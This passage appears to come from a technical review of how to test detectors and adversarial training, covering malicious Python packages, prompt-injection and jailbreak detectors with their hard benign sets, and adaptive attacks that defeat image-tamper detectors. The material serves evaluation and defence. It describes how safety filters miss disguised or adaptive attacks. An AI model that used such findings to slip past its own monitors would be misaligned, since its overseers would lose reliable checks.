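| | Found by both | Only by the trained detector | Only by the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised | 58 | 7 | 1 |
| Undisguised | 176 | 5 | 7 |
| All | 234 | 12 | 8 |

The gain of four is the difference between the 12 malicious packages that only the trained detector found and the 8 that only the other detector found. If the detectors were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about half the time. The researchers emphasise that the trained detector found 10% more disguised packages, 65 against 59, and two fewer undisguised ones. Adversarial training would be expected to help with disguised packages, but the 7-to-1 split on those would still happen by chance about 7% of the time, and the 7-to-5 split against the trained detector on undisguised packages means very little. The breakdown into disguised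 and undisguised packages also leaves out the 100 malicious packages that both detectors missed, so it doesn't give a detection rate for disguised packages.

Those probabilities assume that the packages are independent, but they aren't, because attackers often upload several near-identical packages within a few days. In a later set of live releases, the researchers traced 92 detected packages to 22 campaigns, or about four packages each, so a gain of four detections could come from a single campaign.

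Even if the packages were independent, a 12-to-8 split would have to persist across about 1,700 malicious packages before chance became an unlikely explanation. Collecting that many would take more than a year at the rate in this data.

The later live set is better evidence because the researchers had already settled on 20%. It covers 37 days from March 31, 2025, and contains 216 malicious packages. They tested detectors trained on MalwareBench alone and detectors trained on MalwareBench plus the first live set.

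| Training data | Without adversarial training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| MalwareBench | 147 found, 798 false alarms | 153 found, 792 false alarms |
| MalwareBench and first live set | 167 found, 786 false alarms | 180 found, 781 false alarms |

With adversarial training, the detector found 6 more packages in one comparison and 13 more in the other, with slightly fewer false alarms both times. The detection rate rose by about 3 to 6 percentage points. This is encouraging, but both comparisons use the same 216 packages, and the 13 additional packages could come from three or four campaigns. Adding real packages from the first live set increased detections more, by 20 packages without adversarial training and 27 with it.

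All these comparisons use a 1% false-alarm rate, but the researchers recommend 0.1% for PyPI's maintainers. At 0.1%, the final detector found 92 of the 216 malicious packages, compared with 180 at 1%. The paper reports no result at 0.1% for a detector without adversarial training, so the gain from adversarial training at that rate is unknown.

The false-alarm rate also depended on which packages were scanned. A threshold that flagged 10% of benign releases on PyPI flagged 46 of the 1,596 packages used by a large software company, or 2.9%. Two detectors set to the same false-alarm rate on one collection of benign inputs may therefore have different rates on another.

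## Choosing the benign inputs for a mixed test

A false-alarm rate holds only for the kind of benign input that produced it, so the choice of benign inputs can decide whether adversarial training looks like an improvement. For a content detector, two properties of each test input matter: whether it is harmful and whether someone has altered it. Together they give four cells:

- Clean benign: an ordinary friendly message.
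- Altered benign: a friendly message full of deliberate misspellings.
- Clean harmful: an abusive message in normal spelling.
- Altered harmful: an abusive message with its slurs misspelled to evade a filter.

A mixed test needs more than the first and last cells, even though ordinary messages and disguised attacks are the easiest inputs to collect. The table shows why, using two hypothetical detectors and 500 inputs per cell. The alteration detector flags every altered input and nothing else. The content detector classifies messages by their content, with some mistakes.

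| Cell | Correct answer | Flagged by the alteration detector | Flagged by the content detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean benign | Pass | 0 | 10 |
| Altered benign | Pass | 500 | 40 |
| Clean harmful | Flag | 0 | 475 |
| Altered harmful | Flag | 500 | 450 |

On the clean benign and altered harmful inputs alone, the alteration detector has 100% accuracy and an F1 of 1, while the content detector has 94.0% accuracy and an F1 of 0.938. On all four cells, the alteration detector drops to 50% accuracy and an F1 of 0.5, the same as random guessing, while the content detector's scores barely change (93.8% and 0.937).

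Adding clean harmful inputs would show the abuse that the alteration detector misses, but its false-alarm rate would still be zero. Its false alarms appear only when the test includes altered benign inputs, which Montaruli and colleagues' laboratory test of Python packages lacked.

The alterations should also match across the two classes. If a tester misspells the abusive messages with one program and the friendly ones with another, a detector can separate them by the type of misspelling. It's also best to report separate rates for altered and unaltered inputs in each class, because a pooled false-alarm rate depends on how many altered benign inputs the tester included.

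A test of a tamper detector needs the same four kinds of image: altered deepfakes, clean deepfakes, altered real photographs and clean real photographs. This detector, though, should flag both altered kinds. If every altered image in the test is a deepfake and every clean image is a real photograph, the detector can score perfectly just by recognising deepfakes.

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduces WildJailbreak, a dataset with this four-way design. It contains 262,000 prompt-response pairs for training language models to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. "Vanilla" prompts make a request directly, and "adversarial" prompts wrap it in jailbreak tactics. Both kinds come in harmful and benign versions, and the same system produced both versions of the adversarial prompts. In the paper's experiments, a model needed all four components to refuse the right requests. Training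 on either vanilla or adversarial prompts helped with the other kind, but training on both gave the strongest protection.

### Benign inputs that look like attacks

Hard benign inputs share words, topic or format with attacks. The vanilla benign prompts in WildJailbreak, which resemble harmful requests in form, are an example. Without such inputs, the clean benign cell is too easy, since a detector can do well on it by allowing every recipe request, even if it would block every question about computer security.

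*InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduces NotInject, a set of 339 hard benign prompts for testing prompt-injection detectors. Li and Liu ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of ordinary requests, then picked out those that ranked much higher among the attacks. A language model and three reviewers with security expertise narrowed the list. GPT-4o-mini wrote harmless sentences containing the remaining trigger words, such as "ignore", and the researchers checked the results by hand. The set is divided equally among prompts with one, two and three trigger words.

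Four open-source detectors each flagged more than 40% of these benign prompts. Li and Liu describe the resulting accuracy, below 60%, as close to random guessing. But a detector that flags nothing would score 100%, so even a perfect score on hard benign inputs means little without a detection rate. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) ran eight safety filters on NotInject, and ShieldGemma flagged none of the 339 prompts. On six datasets that contain harmful material, however, two of the three sizes of ShieldGemma had an average F1 of only about 0.35.

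Whether a benign input is hard also depends on what the detector is meant to catch. WildGuard, a filter for harmful content, flagged only 5 of the NotInject prompts (1.5%) in Lek and colleagues' tests. Those prompts contain trigger words meant for injection detectors. WildGuard flagged about 23% of the harmless prompts in PHTest, which sound violent or illegal, such as a question about killing a mosquito.

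Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *CAPTURE*, put NotInject's trigger words into benign requests written for particular applications, such as a travel request for flights to Los Angeles that are "Devoid of any layovers". ProtectAIv2 flagged 27% of the benign requests to a Python assistant but 82% of those to a travel assistant, so developers need hard benign inputs from their own application.

Some other results from CAPTURE look like errors. In five of the six domains, the InjecGuard detector appears to miss at least 98% of attacks and flag at least 98% of benign requests. Reversing its answers would make it almost perfect, so the evaluation probably swapped its two labels. FMOPS flagged nothing in any domain, although Li and colleagues found that it flagged 79% of benign prompts even without the trigger words.

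Kholkar and Ahuja also trained detectors on CAPTURE's own prompts. The detectors raised false alarms on at most 2.1% of benign requests in new test prompts from the same process. Their false-alarm rate on NotInject was 21%, although the training prompts contained NotInject's trigger words. So a detector can learn not to flag those words in one kind of sentence and still flag them in another.

Li and Liu's detector, InjecGuard, did better on NotInject, with a false-alarm rate of about 13%. They found words that the detector flagged even in isolation, then trained it on 1,000 harmless prompts containing those words. None of these prompts came from NotInject, but GPT-4o-mini wrote both sets from the same instructions, so the test prompts probably resembled the training prompts in more than their trigger words.

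### The test sets in PIDS-Bench

*PIDS-Bench* keeps different kinds of input in separate test sets. It trains DeBERTa-v3-FT, DistilBERT and a simple model that looks only at words and word pairs, all on its own training data. It trains DeBERTa-v3-FT and DistilBERT five times each from different random starting points and averages the results. These are the averages for DeBERTa-v3-FT, the best of the three on ordinary prompts, at a threshold of 0.5.

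| Test set | Attacks | Benign prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 2,070 | 1,848 | F1 0.988, false alarms 1.2% |
| Hard benign, external | 0 | 872 | False alarms 31.4% |
| Hard benign, curated | 0 | 600 | False alarms 48.1% |
| Attacks with disguised characters | 405 | 0 | Detection rate 98.7% |
| Medicine, law, finance and code | 1,000 | 1,000 | F1 0.960 |
| Unusual formats | 999 | 999 | False alarms 81.1% |

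Another set, drawn almost entirely from the ordinary test, gives results by attack type. DeBERTa-v3-FT caught at least 95.8% of the attacks in each of the six types, so the attack scores show no sign of a problem.

The external hard benign prompts come from three public collections, OpenAssistant, Dolly and LMSYS-Chat-1M, the last of which contains real conversations with chatbots. The researchers selected prompts by topic, such as security and system prompts, rather than by whether a detector had flagged them. Selecting prompts that a detector had flagged would have inflated that detector's false-alarm rate. The curated prompts were new and fell into eight groups of 75, covering subjects such as security education, technical documentation and fiction.

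At a single threshold, DeBERTa-v3-FT had an F1 of 0.988 and a false-alarm rate of 31.4%. The other two detectors also had F1 scores above 0.96, and each flagged about 46% of the external prompts.

The prompts in unusual formats are the closest the benchmark comes to a set of altered benign inputs. The researchers took 333 hard benign prompts and made three versions of each. DeBERTa-v3-FT falsely flagged 72% of the prompts wrapped in JSON, a common data format, 80% of those padded with other text, and 92% of those given an opening that resembles a system prompt. Because the original prompts were already hard, these rates don't show how often the detector would flag everyday requests in the same formats.

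The benchmark has no benign prompts with disguised characters. The training data contains the same character tricks as the benchmark's 405 disguised attacks, so the 98.7% detection rate on those attacks could come partly from flagging odd characters, as the alteration detector in the first table does. Applying the same disguises to 405 benign prompts would show how much this contributes to the detection rate.

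### Searching for a better threshold

A stricter threshold might have removed the false alarms on hard benign prompts, which are harmless prompts about security. The researchers tried thresholds from 0 to 1, looking for one that gave an F1 of at least 0.95 on the ordinary test and flagged at most 10% of the external hard benign prompts. Even with no false alarms on the ordinary test, an F1 of 0.95 requires detecting about 90.5% of the attacks on that test.

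No threshold met both conditions for any detector. With F1 kept at 0.95 or above, the lowest average false-alarm rate on the external prompts was 22.6% for DeBERTa-v3-FT, 24.1% for the word model and 27.7% for DistilBERT. The lowest rate from a single training run was 12.3%, for DistilBERT.

This result is not conclusive, because the search may have been too coarse. The researchers chose thresholds in steps of 0.002, and if they used the same steps here, they tried nothing between 0.998 and 1. PromptGuard needed a threshold in that range, 0.99988, to bring its false-alarm rate down to 1% in Jacob and colleagues' test. In one training run, DeBERTa-v3-FT gave 32% of the hard benign prompts a score of at least 0.9, and many attacks may score higher still.

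The paper also contradicts itself about thresholds chosen on the whole hard benign set. It gives 15.5% as DeBERTa-v3-FT's lowest false-alarm rate when the detector catches at least half of attacks. But it also says the detector meets the 10% target while catching 92.2% of attacks, which would put F1 above 0.95. Trying every distinct score as a threshold, instead of a fixed grid, would show which claim is correct.

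### A training fix that works on one source

The researchers next added 419 curated hard benign prompts to the training data and retrained the two neural detectors. None of the new prompts appeared in the test sets.

| | DeBERTa-v3-FT, before → after | DistilBERT, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| F1, ordinary prompts | 0.988 → 0.989 | 0.983 → 0.983 |
| False alarms, curated | 48.1% → 0.1% | 48.4% → 1.2% |
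| False alarms, external | 31.4% → 31.0% | 46.1% → 39.0% |
| False alarms, all hard benign | 38.3% → 18.4% | 47.0% → 23.6% |
| F1, medicine, law, finance and code | 0.960 → 0.947 | 0.889 → 0.862 |

The extra training nearly eliminated false alarms on the curated prompts but barely changed DeBERTa-v3-FT's false alarms on the external ones. DistilBERT's 7-point improvement on external prompts varied so much between training runs that it could be chance (p = 0.13). Both detectors got slightly worse on specialised subjects.

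A tester who used only the curated set would have concluded that the problem was solved. The pooled rate is misleading too, because the 600 curated prompts account for most of its drop by half, and a set with more of them would have shown a larger improvement.

A change of threshold doesn't explain the gain. When the researchers applied the retrained detectors' thresholds to the original detectors, the overall false-alarm rate on hard benign prompts stayed near its old level. The number of added prompts doesn't seem to matter much either, since the external false-alarm rate showed no steady change as the pool grew from 100 to 419 prompts. The researchers didn't try adding external prompts to the training data, so a better-matched set might still work.

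Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, report a similarly large improvement. Their text detector, trained on two collections of attacks, flagged 65.2% of NotInject prompts. After they added other NotInject prompts to the training data, it flagged 0.6%. Given the results in *PIDS-Bench*, that drop is good evidence of fewer false alarms on prompts written like NotInject's, but weak evidence of fewer false alarms on hard benign prompts in general.

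### Could writing style explain the false alarms?

*PIDS-Bench* suggests that the detectors rely on words and sentence structures common in attacks, and that the source of a prompt has a smaller effect of its own. The training data allows another explanation. GPT-4o-mini had rewritten every benign training prompt at least once, while many of the attacks apparently kept their original wording. A detector could therefore have learned to treat GPT-4o-mini's smooth prose as a sign that a prompt is harmless. At least three quarters of the external hard benign prompts, those from LMSYS-Chat-1M, were in their users' own words and had not been rewritten.

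The benign prompts in the ordinary test were rewrites too. Comparing the 1.2% false-alarm rate there with 31.4% on external prompts therefore changes both the subject and the style of writing. Separating the two takes four measurements, and the paper provides only part of them for DeBERTa-v3-FT:

| Subject | Rewritten by GPT-4o-mini | Original wording |
|---|---|---|
| Not chosen for security content | 1.2% | At most about 8%, on four specialised collections |
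| Security-related | Not measured | 31.4% |

The 8% comes from the test on medicine, law, finance and code, whose benign texts came from outside collections, apparently without rewriting. With 1,000 attacks and 1,000 benign texts, an F1 of 0.960 leaves room for at most about 82 false alarms. Unfamiliar wording alone therefore didn't push this detector's false-alarm rate anywhere near 31%. (Medical questions, court judgments and computer code are a poor stand-in for casual chat, though.)

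Differences within the external set are also evidence that style alone doesn't explain the false alarms. DeBERTa-v3-FT flagged 59% of prompts with explicit instructions, such as "act as" followed by a role, and 25% of the others. Even a fixed list of keywords and patterns, which isn't trained and so can't have learned anyone's style, flagged 23% of all the hard benign prompts, but only 3.5% of the attacks in the ordinary test.

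Other results suggest that style still plays some part. The word model's strongest signs of an attack were common words such as "and", "the" and "you". The researchers set these aside to look at security terms, but the use of common words would differ between GPT-4o-mini's rewrites and other people's writing, or between short and long prompts. ProtectAI, an injection detector trained on different data, flagged 8.3% of the external prompts and 41.0% of the curated ones. The external prompts therefore aren't especially hard for every injection detector, and something in the benchmark's training data may make them harder for detectors trained on it.

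DeBERTa-v3-FT falsely flagged 37% of the benign prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, 18% from OpenAssistant and 5% from Dolly. Its benign training data included rewritten prompts from OpenAssistant and Dolly but none from LMSYS-Chat-1M, so its lower false-alarm rates on those two collections may reflect familiar subjects, familiar phrasing or both.

Style probably explains some of the false alarms but not most of them, at least for DeBERTa-v3-FT. This would be easy to test directly by having GPT-4o-mini rewrite the 872 external prompts with the instructions used for the training data, then running the detectors again. If the rewriting kept the security terms, any drop in false alarms would be due to style.

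### Rates on hard inputs are not rates in use

The 31.4% rate applies to prompts chosen for their security content. The researchers stress that it doesn't predict how often the detector would block harmless prompts in practice, which depends on how common such prompts are. If a share s of an application's benign prompts resemble the external set and the rest resemble the ordinary test, then

Overall false-alarm rate = (1 − s) × 1.2% + s × 31.4%

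The overall false alarm rate would be about 1.5% for a shopping assistant where 1% of benign prompts touch on security, and about 16% for a help desk where half do. The ordinary test's 1.2% may itself be too low, because it comes from rewritten prompts.

A developer can estimate s from a sample of real prompts and should use false-alarm rates from similar prompts. The 48.1% rate on the curated prompts is a poor choice because the researchers wrote those prompts to provoke mistakes.

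### Variants of the same input

Test sets often contain several versions of one original, such as a prompt, its paraphrases and its misspelled copies. If some versions end up in the training data and others in the test, a detector can score well by memorizing the ones it was trained on, a problem called leakage. Suppose each original has four versions and the tester randomly assigns 80% of all versions to training. For any version in the test, there is then a 99.2% chance (1 − 0.2³) that at least one of the other three is in the training data.

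When benign test inputs or their variants leak into the training data, false alarms look rarer than they are. Assigning each family of variants entirely to training or testing prevents this, and *PIDS-Bench* does so for its main collection. In a four-cell test, a clean input and its altered copy belong to the same family. *PIDS-Bench* also reports finding no identical text shared between its training data and its hard benign set.

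Training and test examples can still resemble each other even when families are kept together. GPT-4o-mini wrote variants of the rarer kinds of attack for both training and testing, and DeBERTa-v3-FT's F1 was 0.997 on the test variants and 0.983 on the other test examples. Prompts from a different author or a later period provide a stricter test.

Hashmi and colleagues tested their model on a later period, using data from a two-phase contest in which people attacked an email assistant. The model predicted which emails would get past the assistant's defences. With a random split, its F1 was 0.821. When they trained it on the first phase and tested it on the second, F1 fell to 0.457. Even the best threshold for the second phase would have raised F1 only to 0.654, which is almost no better than the 0.653 from predicting success for every email, since about 48.5% of emails in that phase got past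 the defences.

### Checking the labels

A harmful input mislabelled as benign counts as a false alarm when a detector correctly flags it. If 0.5% of the "benign" inputs are really attacks, a perfect detector will appear to have a 0.5% false-alarm rate. Label errors of that size hardly matter when a detector flags 31% of these inputs, but they would overwhelm a comparison between detectors with false-alarm rates near 0.1%.

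For *PIDS-Bench*, the first author checked 200 of the 1,472 hard benign prompts and found 3 that weren't clearly benign. A second person, who saw neither the original labels nor the detectors' results, agreed on 199 of the 200. The paper treats the single disagreement as a label-error rate of 0.5%, but two people can agree on a wrong label. The 3 doubtful prompts suggest an error rate of 1.5%, with a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 4.3%. Even if 4.3% of the labels were wrong, most of the false alarms on external prompts would still be false alarms.

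Kholkar and Ahuja report that people agreed with about 90% of GPT-4o's labels for CAPTURE. With that much disagreement, false-alarm rates of 0% and 2% on its benign requests are hard to tell apart.

When a detector raises few false alarms, a tester can check every flagged input labeled benign by hand. The tester also needs to check a random sample of the unflagged ones, because an attack mislabeled as benign that the detector doesn't flag would be scored as correct when it is a miss.

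### How many benign inputs are enough

Statisticians call the earlier limit of about 3/n, for a detector that raises no false alarms on n benign inputs, the rule of three. If a detector's true false-alarm rate is F, the chance of seeing no false alarms among n independent benign inputs is (1 − F)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the F that makes this chance 5%:

F = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

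The strict version of Hashmi and colleagues' full system flagged none of 113 NotInject prompts held out of training. By the rule of three, its true false-alarm rate on such prompts could be as high as about 2.7%. The researchers later rotated the three parts of NotInject so that each served once as the test set, and the same configuration flagged 8 of the 339 prompts, or 2.4%. If the original 113 again produced no false alarms, the other 226 produced all 8.

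NotInject, with 339 prompts, is too small to rank the three filters in Lek and colleagues' comparison. Their own filter flagged none of the prompts, Llama Guard 3 flagged one (0.3%) and NemoGuard flagged two (0.6%). The upper limit on their filter's false-alarm rate is about 0.9%, which is higher than the measured rates of the other two.

These limits assume independent inputs, and variants of one original aren't independent. The 999 benign prompts in unusual formats come from only 333 originals. If a detector usually classifies all three variants of an original the same way, the 999 prompts provide little more information than 333 separate prompts would. When calculating a margin of error, a tester should therefore resample the originals and keep each one's three variants together.

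More test inputs also can't show how much a detector's results vary between training runs. With 872 external prompts, the sampling error on DeBERTa-v3-FT's 31.4% rate is about 3 points either way, but the rate had a standard deviation of 5.3 points across its five training runs. Testers who train one detector with adversarial inputs and one without could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the adversarial inputs, so they should train each version several times.

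## Choosing the adversarial inputs for a mixed test

Making adversarial inputs for a test means attacking a particular model, and the choice of model can change the results by tens of points. In *Measuring the Contribution of Multiple Model Representations in Detecting Adversarial Instances*, Steinberg and Munro (2021) trained 1,025 CIFAR-10 classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. They attacked one classifier in three ways, using images it had labelled correctly, and then tested the other 1,024 on the altered images.

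| Attack | Accuracy of the attacked network | Average accuracy of the others | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step | 21.1% | 61.7% | 40.6 points |
| Ten-step | 0.6% | 41.1% | 40.5 points |
| Tuned to carry over to other models | 0.1% | 5.9% | 5.8 points |

None of these networks was adversarially trained. But a researcher who retrained the first one from a new random start and tested it on the old single-step attacks would probably report a gain of about 40 points in robust accuracy.

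Replaying attacks is even more misleading when the new model has trained on attacks of the same kind. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested two detectors trained on adversarial images of handwritten digits. The detectors caught about 98% of attacks made from new test images to fool the original, undefended classifier. But every attack aimed directly at the defended systems succeeded, and these attacks changed the images only slightly more on average than the replayed ones, by 10% for one detector and 13% for the other. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the detectors did badly even on replayed attacks, because catching 70% of them meant flagging 40% of clean images.

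A fair comparison of an old and a new detector therefore needs a separate set of attacks for each, as in Montaruli and colleagues' laboratory test of Python packages. Both sets should start from the same originals, with the same limit on changes and the same amount of searching. Replaying each set on the other detector is also useful, because if replayed attacks get past a detector more often than attacks made for it, the search against that detector was too weak.

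Testing a detector on a fixed benchmark, such as the 405 disguised attacks in *PIDS-Bench*, only replays existing attacks, unless they were developed against that detector. Replayed attacks can show how the detector does against people who know nothing about it, but not against people who can try out their attacks on it first.

### Why measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

A model's true robust accuracy is the share of inputs that it labels correctly under every permitted change. There are usually far too many changes to check, so testers search for a harmful one and count the input as robust if they don't find any:

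Measured robust accuracy = true robust accuracy + share of inputs with a harmful change that the search missed

The last term can't be negative, so a better search can only lower the measured figure. Random changes make a poor search. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker looking for one might find it quickly.

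An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the defence to improve its search for input changes that fool the model. Carlini and colleagues argue that running existing attacks with their default settings isn't enough, because researchers tuned those attacks against earlier defences. Many attacks follow the model's gradient, which shows how small changes to an input affect its loss. A defence can make these attacks fail by hiding or distorting the gradient, while leaving just as many harmful changes for another method to find.

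The same paper says testers should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. A defender may keep a small secret, such as a cipher key, if it is easy to replace and attackers can't work it out by querying the system.

These recommendations followed a series of failed defences. Carlini and Wagner had examined ten detection methods from seven papers. Six were much less effective than believed even against attackers who didn't know about them. Against attackers who did, five gave no extra robustness, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) later designed attacks for thirteen more defences after studying each one's paper and source code. It cautions that a failed defence may still contain a technique that improves robustness.

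In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) tested an adaptive attack on their own detector. The detector compares a classifier's output on an image with its output on a simplified copy, such as one with fewer colours, and flags the image if the two outputs differ too much. On handwritten digits, the attack succeeded 68% of the time when it could change the image without limit. The researchers then trimmed the changes to 0.3 of the brightness range, and the success rate fell to 1%.

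That 1% probably overstates the detector's robustness, because trimming an unlimited attack to fit the limit doesn't necessarily find the best attack within it. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), Sharma and Chen broke feature squeezing with a stronger attack in 2018.

### Results for each attack and for the worst case

An average over several attacks depends on which ones the tester included. Xu and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 detector against eleven attacks and found an overall detection rate of 84.5%. It caught every successful example of four attacks, but only 55.0% and 20.8% for two of the oldest ones. An attacker who knew this would choose the last one. (The 20.8% appears to be 10 images out of 48, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 34%.)

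Even the lowest detection rate for a single attack can overstate how well a detector performs, because an attacker can try several attacks on the same input. Suppose two attacks each alter the same 1,000 originals, and the detector catches 90% of the altered versions from each attack. If the two sets of 100 misses don't overlap, an attacker who tries both gets 200 inputs through, so the worst-case detection rate is 80%. To calculate this rate, a tester counts an original as caught only if the detector catches every altered version of it.

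The test should also include attacks that the model didn't train on. Steinberg and Munro found that detectors did best on the type of attack they had trained on. Changing the strength of an attack can also change the result a lot. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained a small network on pictures of clothing. The table gives the limits as shares of the brightness range.

| Limit in training | Clean accuracy | Attacked at 0.1 | Attacked at 0.2 |
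|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

The two adversarially trained models perform similarly when attacked at 0.1, but they differ by 60 points at 0.2. These results come from a single small network on an easy dataset, so the size of the drop may not carry over to other models.

A later edition of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) restates Carlini and colleagues' checklist for such tests. Two of its items help to catch a weak search: plotting the attack's success rate against the limit on the size of its changes, and checking that the adaptive attack beats all the others. An attacker with a larger limit can still make every smaller change, so a worst-case attack's success rate can't fall as the limit grows.

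### Which attacked inputs to count

Some attacks fail to change the classifier's answer, and it isn't obvious whether a tamper detector should get credit for flagging them. Xu and colleagues therefore reported three groups separately.

| Dataset | Successful attacks flagged | Failed attacks flagged | Legitimate images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.2% | 20.0% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.5% | 22.2% | 4.9% |
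| ImageNet | 85.9% | 25.0% | 8.3% |

Flagging a failed attack can be useful because it reveals that someone is probing the system, whereas flagging a legitimate image is never useful. The researchers left failed attacks out of their AUC because it is unclear whether a detector should flag them. At a stricter threshold, their MNIST detector caught 78.8% of successful attacks but 69.1% of all attacks, with both figures calculated from the same outputs.

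A hypothetical example shows how much this choice can matter. A tester attacks 1,000 images. The classifier labelled 950 of them correctly before the attack. A detector flags 90% of successful attacks and 20% of the other images. The tester then keeps the detector but replaces the classifier with an adversarially trained one that resists more attacks. For simplicity, suppose clean accuracy and the detector's flagging rates for each group stay the same.

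| Attacked images | Ordinary classifier: flagged / total | Trained classifier: flagged / total |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack, wrong after | 684 / 760 | 342 / 380 |
| Correct before and after | 38 / 190 | 114 / 570 |
| Wrong before and after | 10 / 50 | 10 / 50 |

These counts give four different detection rates for each system:

| Images included | Ordinary classifier | Trained classifier |
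|---|---|---|
| All attacked images | 73.2% | 46.6% |
| Those labelled correctly before the attack | 76.0% | 48.0% |
| Those labelled wrongly after the attack | 85.7% | 81.9% |
| Successful attacks only | 90.0% | 90.0% |

The first rate falls by 27 points even though fewer harmful images get through. Adversarial training turned half of the successful attacks into failed ones, which the detector rarely flags. Counting only successful attacks works well for comparing detectors that protect the same classifier, but it leaves out any improvement in the classifier's own resistance to attacks.

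Steinberg and Munro kept failed attacks in their detector's training and test data. As a result, about a fifth of the "adversarial" images from the single-step attack had not fooled the classifier.

Papers also differ on whether to drop inputs that the model got wrong before any attack, as Carlini and colleagues note. Dropping them can hide a loss of clean accuracy. Under the 0.1 attack, Durgule's two trained models labelled 73.0% and 75.3% of all 10,000 test images correctly, a gap of 2.3 points. As shares of the images each model got right before the attack, the figures are about 84.8% and 89.1%, a gap of about 4.3 points. Each share is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy, so it can rise when a model gets worse on clean inputs. It's safer to attack the same full set of originals for every model and state how many each one got right before the attack.

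For a content detector, the tester also needs to check that the altered input is still harmful. A disguised program that no longer does damage isn't malware, so a detector that lets it through hasn't missed an attack. If the tester dropped harmful inputs that the detector had missed even without a disguise, its detection rate would look too high.

### Scoring the classifier and detector together

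Li and Shoukry's joint rule scores a tamper detector together with the classifier it protects, so testers don't have to decide how to treat failed attacks. An attacked input counts as handled if the detector flags it or the classifier labels it correctly, and a clean input counts as an error if the detector flags it or the classifier mislabels it.

In the example, the system with the ordinary classifier flags 732 of the 1,000 attacked images and correctly labels 152 of the rest, so it handles 884. With the adversarially trained classifier, it handles 922. The joint score therefore rises from 88.4% to 92.2%, while the detection rate over all attacked images falls from 73.2% to 46.6%.

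For the clean half of the rule, suppose the classifier mislabels 50 of the 1,000 clean images, and the detector flags 50, including 10 of the mislabelled ones. The system makes 90 errors, counting the 50 flagged images and the 40 mislabelled images that the detector didn't flag, so its clean accuracy is 91.0%.

Florian Tramèr's *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* uses a stricter version of this rule. The system is robust on an original image only if it accepts and correctly labels that image, and also handles every altered version within distance ε. If a paper doesn't report this score, its error can't exceed the sum of three published rates:

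Robust error with detection ≤ false-alarm rate + miss rate + classifier's clean error

### Why a robust detector implies a robust classifier

Tramèr's conversion of a detector that is robust at distance ε into a classifier that is robust at ε/2 relies on this strict rule. Suppose an attacker has moved an original image x by at most ε/2, producing x̂. The new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector and its classifier on x̂. If the detector accepts the image, return the classifier's label.
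2. If the detector rejects it, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts.
3. Return the label of that accepted image.

The search always finds an image that the detector accepts, because x itself is accepted and is within ε/2 of x̂. Any image it finds is within ε/2 of x̂, and so within ε of x. A robust system either rejects an image that close to x or labels it correctly. Since the detector accepted this one, its label must be correct. The same reasoning explains why a code that can detect a given number of errors in a message can correct half as many.

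This search makes the new classifier too slow to use, but the classifier needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that current robust classifiers seem to be limited by a lack of data rather than computing power. A claim about a detector at distance ε is therefore about as surprising as the same claim about a classifier at ε/2, and what classifiers can do is much better documented.

Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers more robust than the best ones known. One CIFAR-10 detector's published rates implied at least 75% robust accuracy with detection against changes of Euclidean length 2.9. That would imply a classifier with at least 75% robust accuracy at length 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. The published rates for Feature Squeezing on ImageNet implied at least 67% robust accuracy with detection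 at length 1.0, and so a classifier with at least 67% at length 0.5, where the best known had 54%.

The check can't prove that a detector will fail, since its makers might have found a breakthrough. But most of the 14 papers included no tests against adaptive attacks, which is a simpler explanation. For two defences with mathematically proven robustness, the detection and classification results agreed to within two points.

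### An adversarially retrained detector

*Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (Lapid, Dubin and Sipper, 2024) presents RADAR, a method that trains detectors on adaptive attacks aimed at both the detector and the classifier. Before this training, all 18 detectors had an AUC of 1.00 against an ordinary attack, but most scored close to zero against the two adaptive ones. Afterwards, every detector's AUC was at least 0.94 against all three attacks. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the adaptive attacks then had a success rate of at most 6%, and usually zero.

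This is good evidence that the detectors now resist the attacks they trained on, and a closely related one. It's weaker evidence of robustness in general, because several results suggest that the adaptive attacks were no longer the worst case:

- One retrained ImageNet system handled 68.6% of images under an adaptive attack but only 61.1% under the older, ordinary attack. The adaptive attack should have been at least as effective.
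- Attack success generally fell as the permitted change grew. It reached 17% for some limits, compared with at most 6% in the main test at 16/255.
- For one CIFAR-10 system, the bound implies at least 89% robust accuracy with detection at 16/255, and hence a classifier with 89% at 8/255. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison had only 79% against changes half that size.

Lapid and colleagues also found that the attacker's loss stopped improving after a few steps against the retrained detectors. They interpret this as robustness, but it could also mean the search got stuck. An attack that doesn't rely on gradients would help tell the two apart.

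The paper reports no loss of clean accuracy, which is true of the classifier because RADAR doesn't change it. But with 92.4% classifier accuracy and a 5% false-alarm rate, the joint rule gives the whole system a clean accuracy of about 88% if false alarms are spread evenly. The published clean figures are always the same with and without the detector, so they probably leave out its false alarms.

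### Retesting prompt-injection defences

Filters and training methods for language models have had the same problems. In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) retested several of them with adaptive attacks and a wider range of prompts.

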